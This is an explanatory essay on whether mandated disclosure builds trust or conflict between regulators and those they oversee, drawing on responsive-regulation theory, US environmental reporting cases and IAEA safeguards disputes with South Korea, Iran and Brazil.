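# Does mandated disclosure build trust or provoke conflict between regulators and firms?

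## What mandated disclosure is and how it can help or harm relations with a regulator

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give information to a regulator, the public or both. Companies that sell shares must publish accounts, food makers must print nutrition labels, and operators that spill oil into an American river must tell the federal government. Lawmakers often require disclosure instead of regulating conduct directly. They let firms decide what to do but make them reveal it, and count on investors, customers or officials to react. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, note that governments increasingly mandate disclosure for product quality, health care and the environment as well as for finance. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analysed eighteen policies that inform the public and found the information often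 incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its readers. By their count, reported in The American Prospect's review of the book, the US federal government adopted 133 such policies from 1996 to 2005.

Disclosure matters to the firm and the regulator as well as to its readers, because the two go on dealing with each other after the report is filed. A reporting duty might lead them to rely on each other, or it might make them adversaries, each expecting the other to use information against it. Direct evidence on which of these happens is thin. Even for financial reporting, Leuz and Wysocki found that evidence on the causal effects of disclosure rules was "still relatively rare". Researchers seldom have an unaffected group of firms for comparison, and they cannot easily tell whether a better report means a better firm.

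### Who receives the information

When a firm reports confidentially to a regulator, only officials can act on the information, so the firm worries about what they will do. When the firm must publish the information itself, it chooses the wording and emphasis, but anyone can read it, including rivals, journalists and lawyers looking for clients. When the regulator publishes it, as with the car rollover rankings that Fung and colleagues include among their examples, the firm loses control of the wording too, and can dispute the regulator's calculations as well as the policy.

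The cases that follow mix these forms in different proportions. Under nuclear safeguards, states account for their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the accounts. Under REACH, the EU chemicals law, firms file safety data with an agency that publishes much of it. In bank stress tests, regulators use banks' data to calculate losses in a hypothetical recession and publish the results. The newest case is a set of laws in California, New York and Illinois that require the largest AI developers to report certain incidents.

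### Why reporting might build trust

Responsive regulation is the best-developed theory of how firms and regulators come to cooperate. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) address an old dispute over whether firms obey only out of fear or can be persuaded to comply. They propose that regulators start with persuasion, punish a firm that cheats, and forgive it once it reforms.

Part of the argument is game theory taken from the political scientist John Scholz. If an inspector and a firm meet only once, the firm saves money by evading the rules whether the inspector is friendly or harsh, and the inspector does better by being harsh whether the firm evades or not. So the firm evades, the inspector is harsh, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If they expect to meet repeatedly, the inspector can make compliance cheaper for the firm over time by starting out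 friendly, retaliating against evasion, and stopping once the firm complies again. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat.

The other part comes from Braithwaite's interviews and fieldwork in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. Managers there cared about money, but many also cared about their reputation, their patients or obeying the law, and they took offence when officials treated them as crooks. Heavy punishment turned their goodwill into resistance. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted regulators to have a range of sanctions, which they drew as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, then a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. They expected that regulators with the power to impose the harshest sanctions would seldom need to use them.

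Their book is about enforcement generally, but one observation applies directly to disclosure. Friendly inspectors learned far more than those who acted like police. In American and Australian nursing homes, staff gave the inspection team a useful tip during almost every inspection. Mine safety directors would privately tell an inspector that head office had refused to pay for a repair and point to the files that proved it. The friendly inspector could then be tough with head office.

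The same reasoning applies to reporting duties. A firm that reports its own accident is cooperating at some disadvantage to itself. The regulator can respond with leniency, which gives the firm a reason to report the next one. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that volunteered their violations. Early reports also let officials learn of trouble from the firm rather than from a newspaper. But a legal duty to report makes a firm's motives somewhat harder to judge, because a report shows good faith only to the extent that the firm could have kept quiet without being caught. If discovery was certain, the report shows only that the firm understood its own interests.

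The theory's inventors acknowledged its limits. Tit-for-tat needs regulators and firms to meet repeatedly, so it does little against a one-time offender. The conditions that let cooperation grow also let capture grow, meaning that the regulator comes to serve the industry. Among 96 Australian agencies, Ayres and Braithwaite found a cluster that had enormous powers but almost never used them. This fits the pyramid, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that the strategy works only where regulators can bring the law into line with what people in the industry already think is right.

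### Why reporting might provoke conflict

Mandated disclosure can also provoke conflict, because a firm's report can be used as evidence against it. L. O. Ward, an Oklahoma oil operator, challenged this use of a report as far as he could. In March 1975 oil escaped from a pit at a drilling site he leased near Enid and reached a creek in the Arkansas River system. Ward told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in early April, as federal water law required, and later sent a fuller written report. The report was passed to the Coast Guard, which fined him $500.

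Congress had partly foreseen the problem. The statute barred prosecutors from using a spill notice in a criminal case against the person who gave it, except for perjury or false statement. But it also allowed a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each spill. Ward sued, arguing that the government was forcing him to testify against himself. The trial judge rejected the argument but halved the penalty, in part because Ward had cleaned up diligently. The appeals court sided with Ward, but in 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that Congress had meant the penalty to be civil and that the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination therefore did not apply.

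After four years of litigation over $500, the government won the right to fine people based on their own notices. Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Settles Circuit Split, Validates Oil Spill Penalties Based on Self-Notification* (1980) says defendants had challenged the scheme "almost constantly since its inception" in 1970. The case is limited evidence, because operators who reported and paid without a fight left no court opinion behind. But it does show that a duty to disclose can produce reports while souring the people who make them, since Ward reported and then sued.

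Publication lets more people use the evidence. Rivals may learn about a firm's costs or processes. Plaintiffs may find an admission they need, especially in the United States, where many regulatory statutes let private parties sue to enforce them. The political scientist Robert Kagan, in an interview for The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State* (2026), attributed these provisions to a suspicion that officials will not enforce the law adequately. Kagan calls the American style adversarial legalism, meaning that parties and their lawyers, more than officials or judges, drive how policy is made and carried out through legal contest. Kagan thinks one effect is that officials become more legalistic and inflexible.

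Rigid officials and wary firms then make each other behave worse. Ayres and Braithwaite described a cycle in which firms exploit loopholes, the state writes more specific rules to close them, and the rules accumulate without coherence. With reporting rules, firms usually do this by gaming, which means meeting the letter of the rule, or timing their behaviour to it, so that the report looks better than the facts.

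### When a firm reports

A small model shows how the same duty can lead to either result. Suppose a firm has had an accident that its regulator knows nothing about. Reporting will cost it something in penalties, legal fees and lost business. Call that expected cost C. If the firm keeps quiet, there is a chance p that someone finds out, and then a cost F, which includes the penalty for concealment and everything else that follows. A firm that cares only about money reports when

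C < p × F

Suppose a firm that stays silent has a 20% chance of being caught and would then lose $50 million. Silence costs it $10 million on average. If reports are confidential and the regulator is lenient, reporting might cost $4 million, so the firm reports. If the regulator instead publishes every report to inform the public, and the firm expects lawsuits from readers to add $8 million, reporting costs $12 million. The firm then stays silent, and neither the regulator nor the public gets the report.

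The regulator could restore the firm's incentive to report by raising the chance of discovery above 24% (12 is 24% of 50), raising the cost of being caught concealing above 60, or publishing less, so that the expected cost of lawsuits falls below 6. Under the confidential scheme, a chance of discovery of just over 8% was enough. Verification, meaning checks by the regulator or a third party that reports are true and complete, therefore matters even to a regulator who dislikes punishing anyone. Without some chance of discovery, staying silent costs the firm nothing, however lenient the regulator is toward firms that report.

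The same calculation applies to Ward's statute. An operator who hid a spill risked a fine of up to $10,000, or up to a year in prison, on top of the civil penalty. If we ignore prison and assume the full fine, an operator who expected a $500 civil penalty was better off reporting whenever the chance of discovery was above about 5%. With the maximum civil penalty of $5,000, the break-even chance rose to one in three. Raising the civil penalty on operators who reported therefore made hiding more attractive.

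Managers do not decide whether to comply only by calculation. Ayres and Braithwaite saw nursing homes make expensive changes in places where the regulator never prosecuted. The managers explained that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about the residents. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from experience at the US price-control office in the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. The firms that obey unconditionally have a reason not to conceal that F leaves out, so the model describes the pressure on the other 80%.

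### What silence tells a regulator

A firm's silence is harder to interpret than a report, because it is reassuring only if a firm that had an accident would probably have reported it or been caught. Suppose ten of 100 firms have had an accident. If nine of the ten report, one of the 91 silent firms is hiding an accident, or about 1%. If only two report, eight of the 98 silent firms are hiding one, or about 8%. Without a reporting rule the regulator would have guessed 10%, so in the second case it has learned almost nothing about the silent firms.

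This hurts innocent firms as well, because the regulator cannot tell them from the ones that hide. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* describes Benedikt Franke and Dirk Simons's model of which firms hide. The model concerns firms and investors, but the same logic applies to firms and regulators. A firm must disclose when its value falls below a set threshold, and if it is caught staying silent, it pays a penalty in proportion to its misconduct. The worst firms disclose, while those a little below the threshold keep quiet and pass for healthy firms that had nothing they were required to disclose. Heavier penalties or better detection make more of the bad firms disclose, but some middling firms then stop volunteering good news, because silence has become less suspicious.

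### Signs of trust and conflict

Nobody can observe trust directly, so conduct has to stand in for it. Six kinds of conduct serve as evidence in each of the cases:

- refusals to hand over information or to admit inspectors
- appeals against a regulator's decisions
- lawsuits, whichever side brings them
- the quality of the data, including whether independent measurements agree with it
- the timing of behaviour, especially what firms do when nobody is measuring
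- whether those who reported once are willing to report again

Comparing pollution on monitored and unmonitored days can reveal evasion that no one would admit. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors run only one day in six, on a fixed schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to show that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off, because polluters cut back briefly on monitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments were involved. Local governments may also shut monitors down when they expect bad air, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a test for this. These patterns across many places do not prove wrongdoing by any particular firm or government. A September 2025 report, summarised by Oil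 & Gas Watch, found soot 9% higher on the off days at sites that measure one day in three, but states that it did not show malicious behaviour at any specific site.

Lawsuits are the most visible of the six signs and among the easiest to misread. *Litigating within Relationships* (Coglianese, 1996) found that, among organisations that deal with the EPA, those with the most sustained relationships with the agency were the most likely to sue it. Organisations that expect to work with an agency for decades can evidently fight over one decision and keep working with it. Negotiating rules in advance did not prevent lawsuits either. *Assessing Consensus*, also by Coglianese, found that six of the twelve rules whose text the EPA had negotiated with interested parties were challenged in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall.

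Kagan, by contrast, explains American lawsuits by American distrust of bureaucracy. The two views are partly compatible, since Kagan compares countries while Coglianese compares organisations within one. Distrust may well explain why Americans sue regulators more than Europeans do without explaining which Americans sue. There may also be fewer lawsuits than is commonly thought. Coglianese and Daniel Walters reviewed fifty years of EPA rules and court decisions, and they dispute the common picture of an agency under siege from lawsuits, according to Penn Law's *Prof. Coglianese's research debunks myth* (2020).

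A lack of lawsuits is no easier to interpret. Wendy Wagner examined all 90 of the EPA's rules on toxic air emissions and found that courts had reviewed only 8% of them, despite evidence that many of the rules may have had problems from the public's point of view. People stay out of court when they are content, but also when they cannot afford to sue or when the regulator requires so little of them that they have nothing to challenge.

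Good figures can also mislead. China assigned a firm in each city to keep local air monitoring stations free from interference by local officials. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* compares the stations' figures for the following years with satellite measurements, which are less precise but which nobody on the ground can doctor in the same way. The satellite readings dropped at first and then stayed flat, while the pollution the stations reported kept falling.

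## Nuclear material reports, and what followed in South Korea and Iran

Satellites exposed the Chinese monitoring stations because outsiders could measure the same air. The law on nuclear safeguards requires a similar independent check. A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna body linked to the United Nations, count, weigh and sample the uranium and plutonium in its accounts. Most of what the state reports stays confidential. Under the simple model of when a firm reports, good checks and little publication should favour honesty. South Korea and Iran both broke the rules anyway, and their dealings with the agency afterwards were very different.

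### Who reports to whom

A plant operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material and usually reports to a national authority, and the state then reports to the IAEA. In the United States, the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2003) required plants to file an initial inventory and then accounting reports, and a separate rule covered disclosing them to the IAEA.

In the European Union, operators also report directly to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors under the Euratom treaty on atomic energy and passes the reports on to the IAEA. *Commission Recommendation 2006/40/Euratom* (2006) explained the accounting system and the reports operators had to submit. The Commission described an earlier regulation as requiring them to submit a new installation's technical details at least 45 days before it first received nuclear material.

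Safeguards are better evidence of how those who report and those who check treat each other than of how a company responds to the threat of fines and lawsuits. The party that answers to the IAEA is a government, and the agency cannot fine it, close its plants or prosecute its officials. A state may object to any inspector the agency proposes, and its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as it stays in the NPT. The IAEA's strongest step is a vote by its 35-country Board of Governors to report the state to the UN Security Council, so the state's allies and rivals judge its case. Operators, who most resemble the firms in the other cases, do not answer directly to the IAEA and often belong to the state.

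### What the state hands over

The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It divides a country's nuclear sites into "material balance areas", within which someone can measure whatever enters, leaves and remains. The state then owes the agency:

- an initial report on all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect
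- inventory change reports on what came in, went out or changed form, within 30 days of the end of the month
- material balance reports, within 30 days of each physical stocktake
- special reports, without delay, if an unusual event suggests a loss above an agreed limit or makes unauthorised removal possible

Special reports most resemble the accident reports that firms file. The state and the agency negotiate the reporting threshold in a separate annex, so the regulated party has a say in what counts as an incident.

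The state must also send the IAEA design information on every plant, covering its capacity, its layout, the route material takes through it and the operator's accounting procedures. The IAEA uses this to decide where to measure. The information is due before nuclear material arrives, and the IAEA and Iran quarrelled seriously over how long before.

All this opens industrial processes to foreign inspectors, so INFCIRC/153 protects secrets. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It may share what it learns only with its Board and with staff whose work requires it, and it may publish summaries only if the Board and the states concerned agree. If a state considers a drawing especially sensitive, inspectors must study it on the state's premises. A state can also request a special balance area around a commercially secret step, which lets inspectors measure what goes in and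 comes out.

The template also limits routine inspection to 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. Inspectors normally give a day's notice at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. If the state's information seems inadequate, the agency can seek a special inspection, but it must consult the state first. In urgent cases, the Board can call on the state to act at once.

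### Material unaccounted for

After each stocktake, the operator compares what it should have with what it does have. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the formula, which in plain words is:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg, ships 48 kg, and then finds 101 kg on the premises.

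100 + 50 − 48 − 101 = 1 kg

By its books the plant should hold 102 kg, so 1 kg is missing. That need not mean theft. Powder sticks to pipes and filters, some leaves with the waste, and every scale and laboratory sample has an error. Suppose the standard error is 0.5 kg for each stocktake and 0.3 kg each for receipts and shipments. If the errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares:

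√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.82 kg

A gap of at least 1 kg in either direction would then arise by chance in more than one period in five. If better instruments cut the combined error to 0.25 kg, chance would produce such a gap in fewer than one period in ten thousand, and inspectors would have much stronger reason to ask for an explanation.

A discrepancy within measurement error therefore leads to questions, not accusations. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy for each figure it reports for material unaccounted for (MUF). Inspectors can ask the state for clarification, check instrument calibration, take duplicate samples and investigate possible causes. If they accused a plant every time its books failed to balance, an honest operator would soon learn to adjust the books. Where operators count sealed items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the MUF should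 be zero, and any gap calls for investigation.

The same tolerance can hide some theft. At a plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% would be 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. A balance also covers only the material recorded in the accounts. Neither South Korea's nor Iran's secret experiments first came to light through a discrepancy in those accounts.

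### South Korea

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that accept it must declare nuclear research, equipment manufacture and other activities that their nuclear material accounts don't cover. They must also give inspectors access to more places, where the inspectors can take swabs for particles left by nuclear work. South Korea signed in 1999, and its protocol took effect on 19 February 2004.

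On 23 August 2004, in its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. The government said it had discovered this only in June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) sets out what inspectors then learned:

| Undeclared activity | When | Quantity |
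|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg of uranium, enriched to 10.2% on average and up to 77% |
| Production of natural uranium metal | 1980s | about 154 kg |
| Plutonium separation experiment | 1982 | 0.7 g of plutonium in the fuel used |

The enriched uranium contained about 20 mg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, far less than the 25 kg the IAEA uses as a rule of thumb for a bomb. But South Korea had reported neither its uranium enrichment nor its plutonium separation, the two routes to a weapon.

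The disclosure was also less voluntary than it looks. Inspectors found two particles containing plutonium at a Seoul reactor site in 1997. South Korea did not acknowledge separating plutonium when the agency raised the matter in 1999, and admitted it only in March 2004, after a second set of samples confirmed the finding. In December 2002 and April 2003 it refused requests to visit the laser centre. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but would not let them take samples, and it continued to deny that the laser enrichment research used nuclear material. The August declaration omitted some of the conversion to uranium metal, which inspectors uncovered themselves.

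Even the old accounts were wrong. In May 1982 South Korea reported that a small fuel assembly was in the reactor core, when scientists were in fact dissolving it to separate plutonium. In 1983 it wrote the assembly off as unirradiated waste.

South Korea maintained that none of the experiments had government authorisation. It said the institute's president had approved the laser work, in which about 14 scientists took part. If so, this is the closest the case comes to a firm hiding something from its regulator, because the institute did not tell the government about the experiments and the government then had to account for them to the IAEA in Vienna.

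South Korea cooperated after it confessed. Inspectors made three trips between late August and early November, interviewed scientists, took samples and put seals on dismantled equipment. According to the IAEA (2004), on 26 November 2004 the Board called the failure to report a "serious concern", noted that the quantities were small and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued, and welcomed the country's corrective action. The Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. Seoul "escaped with relatively mild criticism", in the words of The Japan Times Weekly's *SOUTH KOREA* (2004). The agency kept checking, and in 2008 it reported its conclusion that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

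### Iran, from exposure to the Security Council

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied that construction broke no rule, because its arrangements with the IAEA required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 it accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build one. By then inspectors were finding violations that the 180-day rule did not excuse: Iran had imported uranium, converted some of it and tested centrifuges with it, all without reporting. An account on New Paradigms Forum, defending the later finding against Iran, argues that Iran made its admissions belatedly, in response to leaks and the agency's own discoveries.

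For two years the Board held off formally declaring Iran non-compliant. Iran agreed with France, Germany and Britain in October 2003 to suspend enrichment, and it began to apply the Additional Protocol voluntarily. It restarted uranium conversion in August 2005. The Board found it in non-compliance that September and voted in February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. Iran stopped applying the protocol the same month and in 2007 announced that it would no longer follow modified Code 3.1. Inspectors could still visit declared sites but had lost much of their ability to look for undeclared ones. Iran restored the wider access in 2016 under a deal with six powers, then withdrew it in 2021, after the United States abandoned the deal.

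Iran contested the 2006 referral, arguing that inspectors themselves had never concluded there was non-compliance. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, called that claim incorrect but conceded that the wording of the agency's reports had caused confusion. In 2003, the agency's staff had stopped feeling obliged to use the word "non-compliance". Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, defended that choice because it lets the staff supply the facts and leaves the accusation to the Board.

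### Iran since the June 2025 resolution

Between 2020 and 2024, the Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate over uranium particles found at places it had never declared. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the Board adopted on 12 June, found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, and cited "extensive sanitization" of sites and inaccurate explanations. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material, which under INFCIRC/153 is enough for a referral without proof of diversion.

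Nineteen countries voted for the resolution, three voted against and 11 abstained. Iran reportedly responded with plans for a new enrichment plant and more enriched material (UN Geneva, 2025). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, citing security and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026).

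Cooperation partly recovered that autumn, when the two sides agreed on a process for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by 19 November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been attacked. The Board then passed another resolution urging Iran to comply fully. The Russian Federation (2025) argued that nothing in the agency's report warranted one. Iran responded to the resolution by formally cancelling the inspection agreement, as Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In June the Board voted 21 to 3, with ten abstentions, for a further resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), which stressed that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally.

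By November 2026 the agency had lost track of the material that concerns it most. Before the 2025 strikes Iran held an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade and possibly enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month but have not done so since June 2025, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). They also do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared that June, which they had been due to visit on the day the bombing began. In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, they inspected only the Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

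The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran at that meeting of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. On 29 November the country's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that inspections must wait until the agency condemns the attacks. Eslami called the suspension a wartime security measure unrelated to secrecy, according to Rahman's *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026).

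The war explains only part of this, because all five earlier resolutions, and the failures to cooperate that the Board listed in June 2025, came before the bombing began. Still, the fear that Iran now expresses about its reports is reasonable. In a letter to the IAEA, it objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked that what it tells the agency not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", the Associated Press reported. A state that expects further airstrikes can see a list of its nuclear sites as a list of targets. Confidentiality rules written to protect trade secrets do little to calm that fear, particularly when journalists regularly obtain the agency's confidential reports.

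### Did cooperation or politics decide the outcomes?

The two histories seem to fit Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation. South Korea admitted its violations, opened its laboratories and received only a rebuke, while Iran concealed its activities, obstructed inspectors and was referred to the Security Council. Another explanation is that the governments on the Board voted according to South Korea's status as an ally of the United States and Iran's as an enemy.

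Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that politics shaped the agency's unequal treatment of South Korea and Iran. The agency reported on both countries in the same week of November 2004, and South Korea had by then admitted to the same kinds of violation as Iran. South Korea had also enriched a trace of uranium to a level useful only for weapons, which Iran had not. Iran has since enriched uranium to 60%, which weakens that last comparison but does not explain how the Board behaved in 2004. Goldschmidt, who considered Iran's legal defence wrong, also judged the Board's handling of Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt inconsistent. Findlay found that every non-compliance case had been politically controversial.

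Still, the Board treated the two countries more alike in 2004 than the charge of a double standard suggests. It had not yet found Iran in non-compliance either, and Iran received some leniency while it was applying the Additional Protocol and negotiating with the Europeans. The Board made that finding in 2005, after Iran restarted uranium conversion, which its safeguards agreement allowed as long as it declared the work. Iran's known failures to report had changed little in the previous two years. Cooperation gained Iran time, but the cooperation that counted went beyond its duty to report, and politics had much influence on how much the Board wanted.

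Libya is a useful check because it was on poor terms with Washington when it gave up a secret weapons programme in December 2003. The Board found Libya in non-compliance and informed the Security Council, but it praised Libya's cooperation and did not seek punishment. In 1992, Romania's government reported a plutonium experiment from the Ceaușescu era. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* lists Romania, South Korea and Egypt as the three cases resolved by a single report. These examples favour the view that correction leads to leniency, though Libya earned its leniency by disarming, which also changed its alliances.

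The size of the violation may matter as much as a country's cooperation or alliances. South Korea's experiments were tiny and had ended, while Iran was building an industrial enrichment plant. A board that cared only about danger would also have treated South Korea more leniently than Iran. Leniency did not depend on a prompt or complete confession. South Korea denied the truth for years and admitted the plutonium work only once particle samples left little room for denial, but to its credit, it stopped resisting after that.

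The best way to tell the two explanations apart would be to find an American ally that kept inspectors out after the Board took up its violations. None of the eight countries that had come before the Board for non-compliance by 2015 fits that description.

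## Brazil's dispute with inspectors over secret centrifuges

Brazil comes close to being that missing ally. It was on good terms with Washington in 2004, when it refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges in a new uranium enrichment plant. But the Board had no violation to take up, because Brazil had declared the plant and disputed only how much of it inspectors could see. Brazil is therefore weak evidence on how the agency treats cheats, but better evidence on what to do when an inspector wants to see a trade secret, a problem many companies share.

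The state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) runs the plant at Resende, west of Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges designed by the Brazilian navy. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift to the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade. Brazil said it would enrich to no more than 5%, enough for its power reactors. Bombs need about 90%, but the same machines can reach that level if operators change the piping or run the gas through again, so inspectors pay close attention to how the machines are connected.

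They also had reason to be careful with Brazil. Squassoni and Fite recount in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that its military government began a secret nuclear programme in 1979, outside international safeguards, and that civilian presidents finished closing it only around 1990. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, long rivals, set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to monitor each other. Since 1994 ABACC and the IAEA have both inspected the two countries under a four-party agreement.

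### The covered machines

Inspectors who visited Resende in February and March 2004, during construction, could not see the centrifuges. In *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility*, the Washington Post story that made the dispute public on 4 April, Slevin (2004) reported that visitors described walls and draped coverings. The panels hid both the spinning rotors and the casings around them, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

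Brazil did not deny any of this. A senior diplomat told Slevin that the agency was free to test the surroundings and the uranium going into and out of the machines, but that its insistence on seeing the machines was political. The diplomat said Brazilians felt "almost offended" by the suspicion. The next day the foreign ministry said in a note, published by Agência Brasil (2004), that Brazil wanted procedures that gave inspectors effective control of the nuclear material and also protected its technological secrets. According to the ministry, ABACC had already accepted Brazil's proposal.

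Brazil said it was protecting the secret of its centrifuges' efficiency. The Arms Control Association reported in *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites* that officials claimed the machines were up to 30% more efficient than any before, though Morrison gives the figure as 25%. The gain reportedly came from magnetic bearings that let the rotor float. The plant cost about $180 million, and Brazil expected it to save only $10 million to $12 million a year on fuel, but hoped to export later.

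Brazil had a respectable legal case. The four-party agreement contains the standard safeguards protections for industrial secrets, and the IAEA had let the navy screen off centrifuges at a small pilot plant for years. But the agreement also gives the IAEA the right and the duty to verify, and Morrison questions whether Brazil could refuse full access.

Under safeguards, inspectors usually see secret technology and keep it confidential, but Brazil did not want them to see its centrifuges at all. Goldschmidt, the former IAEA safeguards chief, told Kassenova for *An Evolving Identity* (2014) that to his knowledge inspectors had never leaked technical information about centrifuges, and that a centrifuge's casing normally hides all its sensitive parts anyway.

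### Why the IAEA wanted to look

The panels could have hidden uranium that never entered the accounts. If someone had connected a second supply behind them and drawn off the enriched product there, the accounts would have shown no unusual amount of material unaccounted for, and the inspectors would have concluded that the plant was less efficient than it was.

Palmer and Milhollin (2004) made this argument in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, published in Science at the height of the dispute. They assumed that the first cascade would do 20,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and that one bomb takes about 3,500. If Brazil turned the whole cascade to weapons, it could enrich enough uranium for five or six bombs a year. If the machines did 30% more work than inspectors believed, the hidden capacity would be 6,000 units a year, enough for between one and two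 more bombs. Inspectors would therefore have liked to know the machines' true output, which Brazil wanted to keep from its competitors.

Removing the panels that hid Brazil's centrifuges would mainly have shown inspectors the piping, without revealing what individual machines could do. Squassoni and Fite note that critics complained the IAEA did not verify this even at centrifuge plants elsewhere.

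The agency was also thinking of other countries. Inspectors had only recently uncovered Iran's enrichment work, and Iran could claim any privilege given to Brazil. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, said Brazil should not be an exception, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). Covered machines had little to do with Iran's later referral to the Security Council.

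### Whose design was it?

Palmer and Milhollin suspected that Brazil was hiding where its centrifuge design came from, and did not believe that it feared a leak. In December 1996, Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. Germany wanted Schaab for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and Palmer and Milhollin wrote that there was evidence that he and other experts had also helped Brazil. An inspector who saw the Brazilian machines might discover a Urenco design.

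Others suspected the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Diplomats told Slevin that the IAEA wanted to learn about Brazil's suppliers.

Brazil's science minister, Eduardo Campos, said the technology was entirely Brazilian, and one scientist called the Khan story "absurd". Campos was probably exaggerating. Morrison describes technicians trained in Germany and a West German lathe that Brazil secretly imported in the 1980s. But help with an earlier machine does not prove that Brazil copied the later one, and the sceptics, who had not seen the centrifuges either, relied on history and inference. Some critics said Urenco had tried a similar bearing design and dropped it as inefficient. If so, the commercial secret was worth less than Brazil claimed, but that would not show who designed the centrifuges.

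The covers would have looked the same whatever the motive for them. A smuggled blueprint would also have embarrassed Brazil in a different way from diverted uranium, which the safeguards agreement exists to detect.

### From the October visit to the agreement

The two sides negotiated for months. In early October the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, visited Brazil and said he was confident that it had no interest in a nuclear weapon. The United States still pressed for full access because it worried about encouraging Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*.

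On 18 October the IAEA accepted Brazil's limits for a trial visit. The next day three inspectors, an American, a French national and a South African, toured the plant with Brazilian and ABACC officials. They saw pipes, valves, connections and sampling points, but not the centrifuge frames. Odair Dias Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, said the IAEA used to demand complete access and now accepted that it could do without it. The agency declined to comment, the Arms Control Association reported in *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. That month protesters welded shut the entrance to Brazil's nuclear headquarters.

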